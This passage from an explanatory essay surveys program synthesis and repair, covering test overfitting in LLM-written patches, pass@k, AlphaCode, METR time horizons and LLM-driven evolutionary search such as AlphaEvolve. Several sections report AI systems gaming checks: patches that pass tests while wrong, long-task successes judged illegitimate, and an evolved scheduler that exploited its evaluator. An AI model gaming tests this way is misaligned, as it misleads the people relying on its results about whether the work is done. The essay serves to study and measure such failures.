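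The students overfitted too, and neither tool did significantly better than they did, so the problem isn't limited to random edits by a machine. Le, Thung and colleagues later found overfitting in repair tools that use symbolic execution and synthesis instead of random search.

### The same gap in language-model repair

LLMs write far better patches than GenProg did. Most evaluations of their patches use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The model reads the issue and the code, then writes a patch. The issue counts as resolved if the patch passes hidden tests written by the project's developers.

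*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited 33 studies of how well tests identify correct patches. The table below gives results from three studies of LLM patches: *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), the PatchDiff audit, and *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Every patch in the table had already passed some set of tests.

| Further check | Patches that had passed | Failed or flagged |
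| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden tests, after model-written tests (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Hidden tests, after model-written tests (GPT-4o) | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| All of the developers' tests (PatchDiff) | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| Comparison with the developers' own patch (PatchDiff) | 877 | 260 (29.6%) |
| Strengthened tests (SWE-ABS) | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The percentages measure different things, because the patches and the checks differ. In the first two rows, the system wrote its own tests from the issue. When it revised its code to pass more of them, 22 more patches passed for each model, but the number of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. Revision produced some good patches, but most of the gain was overfitting. Both models are now old.

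Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks. They had an LLM write patches that were subtly wrong but passed the existing tests, and then write tests to catch them. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank from first to fifth. One task, in the web framework Django, was to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' patch converts any other value to text first. 25 of the agents' patches don't, but they passed the original test because it used a text password. Numeric passwords don't appear in the issue as Yu and colleagues summarise it, so it is debatable whether all 25 are wrong.

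In the PatchDiff study, reviewers inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently from the developers' patch. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

The number of weak test suites found also depends on how thoroughly researchers look. A year before SWE-ABS, *UTBoost* (2025) had found only 26 tasks in the same benchmark with insufficient tests. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used formal verification to check patches from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and found flaws in about a quarter of those that passed every hidden test.

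METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines whether project maintainers would accept AI-written code, which is a broader standard than passing tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. Maintainers can reject code that works, so this figure is not an error rate. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments. METR does not claim that the result shows a fundamental limit on their abilities.

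### More tests

For a fixed set of candidates, an extra test can only shrink the set that passes. Whether it removes the right ones depends on its expected output. One repair tool in Wu and colleagues' audit generated extra tests by running the faulty program and using the recorded outputs as the expected ones. These tests reduced new breakage in 16 of 19 cases. For incomplete repairs, they helped in two cases and hurt in two. They can hurt because a recorded output can be the fault that needs fixing.

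Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a code contribution to check that particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. Yu and colleagues had this problem with the tests they added. According to Wu and colleagues, an inspection found new tests tied to details of the developers' patch in 53 of the 500 tasks, and Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

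*SWEPatchTest* (2026) measured both kinds of error, using 619 tasks and 82,579 candidate patches. The model-written tests that were best at rejecting incorrect patches rejected 88.57% of them but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. At those rates, a suite would pass only about 50 of the 100 correct programs in the calculation above, along with about 114 of the 1,000 wrong ones. The share of correct programs would rise from 9% to about 30%. The benchmark counts a patch as correct if it passes the official tests, so any incorrect patch those tests miss is labelled correct.

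### Held-out tests

A held-out suite reveals overfitting that the visible tests can't, as it did for Smith and colleagues. In the truth-table example, suppose six of the 12 open rows are held out. A function picked at random from the 4,096 has a 1 in 64 chance of passing all six, so most overfitted functions fail. But 64 functions still pass all 26 tests, and 63 of them are wrong on at least one of the six untested rows.

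The suite also stops being held out once its results affect which program is chosen. A team that generates 1,000 programs and keeps one that passes the hidden tests has used a larger test suite, and the selection calculation applies again. Keeping the tests secret doesn't make them independent. If the same person or model writes both suites from the same misreading of the requirements, a wrong program can pass both.

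### Questions to the user

Because FlashFill keeps every program that fits the examples, it can run them all on the remaining rows of the spreadsheet. It highlights a cell if their outputs differ, and the user can then settle the case by picking one of the proposed outputs or typing another. Gulwani's tool also flagged examples that looked like mistakes. When a user had typed "Kimberley" for a row that contained "Kimberly", it prompted the user to check whether they had meant "Kimberly".

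Narrowing the truth table's 4,096 possible functions to one takes 12 questions. A spreadsheet usually needs far fewer, because programs that agree on every row of the sheet are interchangeable for the job at hand, though they may disagree on next month's rows. The tool asks no questions when all the programs it can express agree, even if all of them are wrong. The user also has to know the answers, and the PatchDiff reviewers often didn't.

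### Short programs

A preference for short programs is mathematically justified because there are few of them. Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that it passes m tests, drawn at random from the inputs it will receive in use, is less than (1 − ε)^m. If the search considers N programs, the chance that any program this bad passes all the tests is less than N(1 − ε)^m. With a million programs, an error rate of 1% and 2,000 tests, this bound is about 0.2%. With a trillion programs, it is far above 1 and so provides no guarantee.

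This argument works for any list of a million programs, short or long, provided that someone fixed the list before seeing the tests. It still allows a program to be wrong on up to 1% of inputs, and it fails if the tests are not typical of real use, as is usually the case when developers write them by hand.

In program repair, the shortest change that passes is often a deletion. GenProg already trimmed its patches to the necessary edits, but Smith and colleagues found that this did not reduce overfitting. Whether a program is short also depends on the language it is written in. In Gulwani's tool, counting slashes was the simple program because the language lacked one word, "pictures", that would have let it express what the user meant.

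## Neural networks that write programs

Gulwani chose FlashFill's ranking rules by hand, but a neural network can learn such preferences from data. The network can then guide a symbolic search towards the more likely programs, or write whole programs itself for another part of the system to check.

### DeepCoder

Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016), in *DeepCoder*, trained a network to steer. The programs are short sequences of operations on lists of whole numbers, and the specification is five examples of input and output. One example looks like this:

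- Input: −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11
- Output: −12, −20, −32, −36, −68

Every number in the output is negative and divisible by 4, and the numbers are in decreasing order. These are strong hints that the program keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the result, which is what it does. The network learned to pick up such hints and gives each of the language's 34 functions a probability of appearing in the program, but it writes no code.

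An ordinary enumerator then tries the programs it can build from the most probable functions. If none fits the examples, it adds the next most probable function and starts again. Balog and colleagues assume, as a simplification, that search time is proportional to C^T for C available functions and programs of T steps. On that assumption, a search for a five-step program runs about 450 times faster with 10 functions than with all 34, since 3.4^5 ≈ 454.

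On three-step programs, the time limit needed to solve 60% of the test tasks fell from 861 milliseconds to 27. For a depth-first search, which used the same predictions only to decide what to try first at each step, the limit fell from 314 milliseconds to 110. Balog and colleagues suspect that depth-first search gained less because the network predicts whether a function appears anywhere in the program, whereas this search benefits mainly from predictions of which function comes first.

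A bad prediction only slows the search. The enumerator still rejects any program that fails the examples, and it eventually tries the functions predicted to be unlikely.

Balog and colleagues also trained a network to write the whole program, one piece at a time. It was competitive only on programs of one or two steps.

### Codex and pass@k

Five years later, networks could write whole programs that worked. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems they wrote by hand. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description in English, and the finished function must pass a handful of tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when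 it had 100 attempts at each and only one had to pass.

The chance of success varied widely between problems. Codex had a 17% chance per attempt of writing a correct program to add up the odd numbers in a list's even positions. On a small decoding problem it had a 0.5% chance per attempt, so 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one correct program.

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n programs for a problem and counted the c that passed. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n − c, k) of these choices contain only failures. So

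pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Suppose 2 of 10 programs pass and k is 5. Then C(8, 5) = 56 and C(10, 5) = 252, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. It is tempting to take the success rate as 2/10 and compute 1 − 0.8^5, which gives 0.67, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

A high pass@k means that the search reached a passing program, which is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. A further-trained version, Codex-S, produced at least one passing program in 100 attempts on 77.5% of problems. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the attempt the model gave the highest average probability, it passed on 44.5%. On a third of the problems, then, at least one attempt passed, but a user without tests who relied on the model's ranking would have received a failing one.

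### AlphaCode

Programming contests make this selection problem explicit, because contestants see only a few example tests and are penalized for wrong submissions. In a typical problem, Backspace, contestants are given two strings and must decide whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by sometimes pressing Backspace instead of a letter. Nothing in the problem statement suggests a method. One working method compares the strings from the end and, at each mismatch, drops two letters from the first string: the one that Backspace replaced and the one it deleted.

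AlphaCode, a DeepMind system, wrote a program that does this. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe how it gets from a problem statement to at most ten submissions:

1. Generate up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, the system attaches random difficulty ratings and topic labels to the problem.
2. Run them on the example tests in the problem statement and discard those that fail. Only 0.73% of the largest model's programs passed on average, which would leave about 7,300 out of a million.
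3. Have a second network write new test inputs, run the surviving programs on these, and group the programs that give identical outputs.
4. Submit one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

The third step doesn't require correct answers because it only compares programs with each other. Li and colleagues suggest that starting with the largest group works because programs can be wrong in many different ways, while correct ones behave alike. But if many programs are based on the same misreading of the problem, the largest group will be wrong.

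In simulated entries to ten contests on the Codeforces platform, AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3% of participants, close to the median. Extra samples helped, but each tenfold increase added less than six percentage points to the share of held-out problems solved. The best system solved 21.0% with 1,000 samples per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million.

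To check whether programs that passed the tests were correct, Li and colleagues also read one accepted program for each of 50 problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved. On HumanEval, 30% of these programs were wrong. On their own contest data, 62% were wrong before they added more tests, which they made by altering existing inputs and keeping those for which 30 known correct solutions gave the same output. The extra tests reduced this to 4%, although 46% of the accepted programs were still either wrong or too slow.

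### Learning from execution results

AlphaCode discards programs that fail without using them to improve the network. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system writes a program, runs it and turns the outcome into a reward. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make rewarded programs more likely.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes in full one such system, built at NVIDIA. At each training step, the smaller model, Nano-CC, writes 16 solutions to each of 64 problems. A solution that earns full credit on the tests gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. Training then compares each solution's reward with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing solutions score 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below. The model learns only from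 problems it solves on some attempts but not others, because when all 16 solutions pass or all fail, none differs from the average.

Ficek and colleagues measured each stage on the six problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main contest for school students. The maximum score was 600, and a gold medal required at least 438.3 points.

| Stage of Nano-CC | Score |
| --- | --- |
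| Starting model | 130 |
| After training on another model's worked solutions | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 |
| With five rounds of feedback and revision | 468 |

Reinforcement learning contributed surprisingly little here. Ficek and colleagues think this is partly because the earlier training had already taught the model so much. They also point to the reward, which comes only once, at the end of a solution that can run to 255,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and so gives little indication of which steps helped. When they skipped the worked solutions and applied reinforcement learning to the starting model, its score rose only from 21.7% to 24.9% of the maximum. They stopped that run after 30 steps, so it doesn't show what a much longer one could achieve.

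### Writing, running and revising

The last row of the table comes from a coding agent, which is an LLM connected to software that can open files, run commands and return the output. The agent reads the request and the existing code, makes a change, runs the program or its tests, reads the errors and tries again. An error message such as "index out of range", raised on an empty list, serves the same purpose as a counterexample in CEGIS. But an agent usually has no verifier, so it stops when the available tests pass or when it judges the work finished.

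In Ficek and colleagues' version, the model writes up to 200 programs per round. The system picks ten that differ from each other, submits them to the contest's judge and gets a score for each part of the problem. The next prompt contains the best scores so far and three earlier solutions. Five rounds use all 50 submissions the contest allows.

Revision may improve scores less than the table suggests. When Ficek and colleagues took 200 independent programs from the same model and kept the best score on each part of each problem, the total was 461, almost the same as the 468 with revision. Their larger model, Ultra-CC, scored 505 without revision and 502 with it. Revision needed only 50 submissions per problem instead of 200, which matters a great deal in a contest but less to someone who can run the tests freely.

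The kind of feedback also mattered. On problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the judge reports only whether a program passed every test, Ultra-CC stopped improving after two rounds. In Pereira and colleagues' planning experiments, specific feedback also worked better than a score alone.

### The search and the specification

These systems still search a space of programs, but that space now includes anything the network can write, and the network's probabilities determine which parts are searched most. Sampling, filtering, grouping and retrying are all ordinary forms of search. An LLM can also propose the edits in an evolutionary search, which GenProg made at random.

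Part of the search now takes place in the model's reasoning within each attempt. AlphaCode drew up to a million programs of at most 768 tokens each. Ficek and colleagues' system was limited to 1,800 candidates per problem for the 2026 olympiad, but in tests on the 2025 problems one attempt averaged about 84,000 tokens. Most of those tokens are reasoning, in which the model can start on an approach, detect a flaw and drop it before writing any final code. No external evaluator checks these intermediate decisions.

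When a request is in plain language, the specification includes both the text and the reader's interpretation of it. The request has to be translated into checks that the evaluator can run. In HumanEval and in contests, people wrote the tests in advance. In the final round of the 2026 olympiad run, the model did part of the translation. It read the problem statement, wrote programs to generate test inputs, and wrote a script that ranked 1,000 candidates for submission. A misreading of the statement could therefore affect both the candidates and the script.

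Everyday requests are less precise. "Make the export faster" doesn't specify how much faster, on which files, or whether the output may change. The existing tests probably check the output but not the speed. The model fills in the rest from what people usually mean by such requests, much as FlashFill's ranking did, except that nobody can inspect the model's rules.

### What coding agents can do in late 2026

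METR measures AI agents by their "time horizon", the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how it is calculated. A model attempts each of about 230 tasks, typically eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person would need, and the horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

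In March 2025 the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, was about 50 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), which follows METR's published data, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, down from 14.5 hours before METR corrected the figure in March 2026. Opus 4.6 is now several releases old, but as of October METR had no horizon for its successor, Opus 4.7, or for GPT-5.5. *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days. Extrapolating at that rate for nine months from March 2026 gives a horizon of around 50 hours, a little over four times that of Opus 4.6.

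The measurements are least reliable for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that METR had timed people on five of them and estimated the times for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate. According to Metavert, reviewers also judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

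Contest results are easier to interpret because people attempt the same problems under a time limit.

| Contest | AI system | AI result | Best human result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | 11 |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026 (algorithms) | OpenAI | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
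| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA's Ultra-CC | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 |

*OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that OpenAI's system had the same five hours as the students at the ICPC and sent its programs to an official judge. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest one on its ninth submission. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025) confirmed that the models could run code but had no internet access. Google DeepMind (2025) calculated that Gemini, which solved ten problems, would have placed second among the university teams.

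The AtCoder match was an exhibition at an event that OpenAI sponsors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that six months earlier the company's models could not have solved most of the problems.

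Ficek and colleagues ran their olympiad system during the contest and under its time limits, but unofficially and without supervision. It used up to 760 GPUs, the specialised chips that run such models, so it did not compete with the human contestants on equal resources. In five later runs with a more general version of the method, the score averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. At least one of those runs would have scored just below the best human.

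At the leading AI laboratories, AI now writes most of the code, but that share is weak evidence of how much of the planning and checking people still do. Contest programs are short, and their problem statements are far more precise than most requests at work. The patches that project maintainers reviewed for METR were closer to ordinary software, and passing the tests was often not enough to satisfy the maintainers.

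### Search or recall

LLMs are trained on large amounts of published code, so a model that produces a correct program may have seen it before. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems in the HumanEval benchmark by hand for this reason, noting that more than ten public repositories contained solutions to Codeforces problems. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so later models may have trained on its answers.

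Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, compared AlphaCode's programs with human ones and found an average maximum similarity score of 0.56. Four of AlphaCode's programs exactly matched a human's, all on easy problems. These matches are weak evidence of copying, because an easy problem may have only one or two natural short solutions, so two people could independently write the same one.

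Li and colleagues tested for copying more directly. All of AlphaCode's training data was public by 14 July 2021, and all of its test problems appeared later. Submitting complete solutions from the training data solved none of the new validation problems. They also looked for the longest stretches of code that AlphaCode's correct solutions shared with the training data, and concluded that the system was not solving problems by copying sections of old programs.

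Live contests rule out the simplest form of recall, retrieving a stored answer to the same problem. Ficek and colleagues ran their system before the 2026 olympiad problems were public. At AtCoder, OpenAI's system solved one problem only after several failed attempts and about three hours, which looks much more like search than recall.

The best reply in favour of recall is that a new problem rarely needs a new idea. Contest setters build problems from known techniques and already know a solution to each one. A model trained on thousands of worked solutions may only have to recognise which two or three techniques to combine, and comparing program texts won't detect a borrowed method in new code. In Ficek and colleagues' table, the largest gain from training came from imitating worked solutions to older problems, which fits this view.

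But a program search also chooses and combines known parts. DeepCoder built every program it found from 34 familiar functions, which could be arranged into about ten billion five-step programs. Human contestants also rely on techniques from old problems. Codex's success rate rose from 28.8% to 70.2% with repeated attempts, which would be odd if it were simply recalling whole answers, although repeated attempts could also help a model that remembers a solution imperfectly.

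An algorithm that improves on everything published is stronger evidence that a system does more than recall, because no published text contains it. LLMs have produced such algorithms as part of evolutionary searches. A sceptic can credit these discoveries to the evaluator, which picks the rare improvement out of many variations on known code, but would then be conceding that the system as a whole does more than recall. Running the same search with the same evaluator and a weaker source of proposals could show how much of the credit belongs to the network.

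## Evolutionary search over programs

For its first few decades, evolutionary search made new candidates through random edits, as GenProg did. LLMs now propose the edits, and the search has produced new mathematical constructions and faster code for data centres. It is harder to establish how much of this success comes from evolution and how much from the model and the evaluator.

### Koza's genetic programming

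The computer scientist John Koza gave the method its standard form in the 1992 book *Genetic Programming*. Each candidate is a tree. The program x × x + 1, for instance, has "+" at the top, "×" and 1 below it, and two x's below the "×". The user chooses which operations may appear inside the tree, which inputs and constants may appear at its tips, and how to score the result. A run then goes like this:

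1. Generate a population of random trees.
2. Run each tree on the test cases and compute its score.
3. Pick parents at random, giving better scorers a higher chance.
4. Build the next generation. Crossover cuts a branch from each of two parents and swaps the branches. Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. Some parents carry over unchanged.
5. Go back to step 2, until a program is good enough or the allotted generations run out.

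Koza typically ran 500 trees for 51 generations. Crossover produced 90% of each new generation, and most runs used no mutation at all.

Suppose the target is x² + x + 1 and the evaluator adds up the errors at x = −1, 0, 1 and 2, so a lower score is better. Crossover swaps the "1" in parent A with the "(x + 1)" in parent B.

| Program | Outputs | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 1, 1, 3, 7 | – |
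| Parent A: x × x + 1 | 2, 1, 2, 5 | 4 |
| Parent B: (x + 1) × x | 0, 0, 2, 6 | 4 |
| First child: x × x + (x + 1) | 1, 1, 3, 7 | 0 |
| Second child: 1 × x | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 10 |

Each parent has five places to cut, which makes 25 possible swaps and 50 possible children. Four of the 50 are exactly right, 18 have the same error as their parents, and 28 are worse. More than half are worse even in this favourable example, where both parents were a single swap away from the answer. The search makes progress only because selection favours the few good children.

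### Why random edits break programs

The parts of a program depend on each other. The program "if x ≤ y then y else x" returns the larger of two numbers. It has four tips, and a mutation might change any one of them to another of x, y, 0 and 1. None of the 12 possible mutations produces a program that always returns the larger number.

Koza chose operations that accept any value, so that any branch fits anywhere and every child at least runs. But in ordinary source code, a random edit can remove a bracket or delete the line that defines a variable, and then the program doesn't compile.

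However, many random edits do no visible harm. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2014), Schulte and colleagues tested 22 programs and found that over 30% of random mutations left the test results unchanged. But harmless edits are rarely useful, and the odds of finding an improvement fall quickly when it needs several edits at once. If each edit independently has a 30% chance of being harmless, the chance that five edits are all harmless is about 0.24%.

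Genetic improvement avoids part of this problem by starting from software that already works. GenProg used this approach to look for bug repairs, and other researchers used it to make programs faster. In *Optimising Existing Software with Genetic Programming* (2015), Langdon and Harman evolved a version of Bowtie2, a 50,000-line program for matching DNA sequences, that ran 70 times faster on average on their data and gave slightly better results. Petke and colleagues (2014) made MiniSAT, a solver for logical formulas, 17% faster on one class of problems, partly by transplanting code from other versions of the solver. These searches adapted existing code to a particular kind of input. They could delete, copy and rearrange lines, but could not write a new algorithm from an idea.

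### FunSearch

An LLM can change several parts of a program consistently in one step and can apply common techniques learned in training. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023, used an LLM in place of random edits.

Its best-known result concerns cap sets. In n dimensions, a point is a list of n digits, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if their digits in every position add up to a multiple of 3. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, so checking every possible collection is infeasible.

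FunSearch looked for a program that builds a good set. A fixed part of the program went through the points in order of priority and added each one unless it would complete a line. The search changed only the short function that assigned the priorities, starting from a version that gave every point a priority of 0. The prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, the worse one first, and the LLM wrote the next. The evaluator ran it and counted the points in the resulting set.

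FunSearch stored working programs in separate sub-populations called islands. Periodically, it cleared the worse-performing half of the islands and restarted each with a good program from a surviving island. A promising line of programs could therefore spread, but not to every island at once.

The search found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, compared with 496 for the best previously known. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can easily check the set by confirming, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in it. FunSearch also found rules for packing items into bins as they arrive, and these beat standard rules such as "use the fullest bin that has room".

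### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, extended the method to much larger programs. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that the new system can evolve hundreds of lines of code in any language, needs only thousands of LLM samples, and does better with better models. They note that FunSearch evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples, and did not benefit from larger models.

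A run has these stages:

1. **Seed program.** The user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and puts markers around the blocks that may change. The rest of the file is fixed. The user also writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores.
2. **Prompt.** The system picks a program to improve, along with several earlier ones as inspiration, and puts their code and scores in the prompt. Users can add equations or research papers. An LLM can also suggest instructions for the prompt, which the system evolves in a separate database.
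3. **Proposed change.** The LLM replies with passages to find in the current program and new text to replace them. In the original system, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
4. **Evaluation.** The new program starts with small or easy tests and moves on to harder ones only if it does well enough.
5. **Storage.** The program and its scores go into the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

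Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt includes an earlier network with an accuracy of 79.6% and the current one with 86.2%. The LLM's output includes a comment that the current network is small and could benefit from more regularisation, a way of reducing overfitting. The LLM then replaces three blocks of the network with six and changes the training method to match, a combination that random edits would almost never produce.

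The database has to keep the population varied as well as good. AlphaEvolve combines islands with an idea from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that groups candidates by a feature such as program length and keeps the best in each group. A good short program can then survive alongside a long one that scores higher. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, uses five islands by default, and after every 50 candidates each island copies its top 10% to its neighbours.

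### From matrix multiplication to data centres

The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

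Saving one multiplication in 49 compounds when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. A 1,024×1,024 matrix has five such levels, so the method needs 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but those methods cannot be nested in this way. An earlier AI system had also reached 47, but only for arithmetic modulo 2. Soon after AlphaEvolve's result, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found a 48-multiplication version that doesn't need complex numbers.

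AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method by evolving a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. It started from a standard version of the program and changed it in 15 successive mutations. One mutation added a penalty that pushed the numbers in the solution towards whole and half values. The evaluator then rounded them to exact values, so a method that was only approximately correct could not pass. AlphaEvolve's programs improved on the best known result for 14 matrix sizes.

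Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some of the gains were very small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres so that all touch a central one; the previous record was 592.

The most valuable practical result was a scoring rule for assigning jobs in Google's data centres. If a job would take a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is

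−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of its processor capacity and half of its memory, and about −10.1 if the job would take 90% of the processor capacity and 10% of the memory. The scheduler picks the first, because the second would be left with plenty of memory but almost no processor capacity. Google tested the rule on recent workloads that were not used in the search, then put it into use. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The rule ranks only machines that can already run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't put the job on a machine that is unable to run it.

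Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) also presents a simplified arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips and a faster routine that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from the circuit, but Novikov and colleagues report that other design tools independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

### A commercial product and cheap copies

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report that the logistics company FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4%, and that the payments company Klarna doubled the throughput of a training pipeline after the system explored nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. These are customers' success stories in a product announcement that includes no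 failures. In another, from Old Dominion University, AlphaEvolve is said to have rediscovered a published model of mortality in old age "with no prior knowledge of that literature". But the model dates from the 1990s, and it may well have been in Gemini's training data.

Google has continued to use the system on its own software. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a 20% reduction in the extra data that Spanner, a large Google database, writes to storage for each request. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for removing data from a cache, work that had previously taken people months.

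Encryption is a more demanding use, because a fast program with a subtle error could be worse than a slow one. Fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to process data without decrypting it, but is extremely slow. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used 100 of Google's AI chips to time candidate programs. Within 24 hours, the search cut a central operation of one encryption scheme from 10 milliseconds to 4. The largest gain came from removing a conversion to 8-bit integers that the data didn't need. Two operations in another scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

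The evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the result and compared it with the right answer. It also rejected settings below a standard level of security. A programmer still reviews the winning code before it goes into the library, because Gorantala and colleagues had no automatic way to prove it equivalent to the old version.

Others have had results with far smaller budgets. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to fit as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones, without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine intersections. At a cost of $15 to $30 per grid size, OpenEvolve found three grids that matched the known upper limit, which settled those cases. It also produced lower bounds for 41 other sizes, but Bhan and colleagues knew of no earlier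 explicit bounds to compare them with. On seven sizes with a known answer, it reached that answer four times.

### What evolution adds

Novikov and colleagues partly tested whether evolving programs works better than drawing many independent ones from an LLM and keeping the best. They gave the LLM the same seed program every time, so that it could not build on its own improvements. Results were clearly worse on both tasks they tried, matrix multiplication and touching spheres. On matrix multiplication, they also ran the full loop with only a small model, and this too did worse. The results therefore depend on the quality of the proposals as well as on the evaluator.

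*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) argues that most comparisons between evolutionary search and independent sampling are unfair. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and several earlier ones, so each proposal in the paper's experiments used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens. An independent attempt needs only the task description and used about 4,000 to 6,000. When both methods generate the same number of candidates, evolutionary search therefore uses about six times as many tokens.

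Their October 2026 study tested three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each pairing of system and task. It compared them with sampling, which made 8,000 independent attempts per task. Both methods used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The table shows how far evolution's best score exceeded sampling's after excluding programs that exploited the evaluator.

| Task | Equal number of candidates | Equal tokens |
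| --- | --- | --- |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Broadcasting data cheaply | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Serving language models | 0% | 0% |

Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage "largely vanishes" when token use is equal, but correcting for tokens reduced the average advantage only from 9% to 7%. Removing the exploits made a much bigger difference. On transaction scheduling, one system had appeared to beat sampling fivefold with a program that scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, but its real advantage was 2%.

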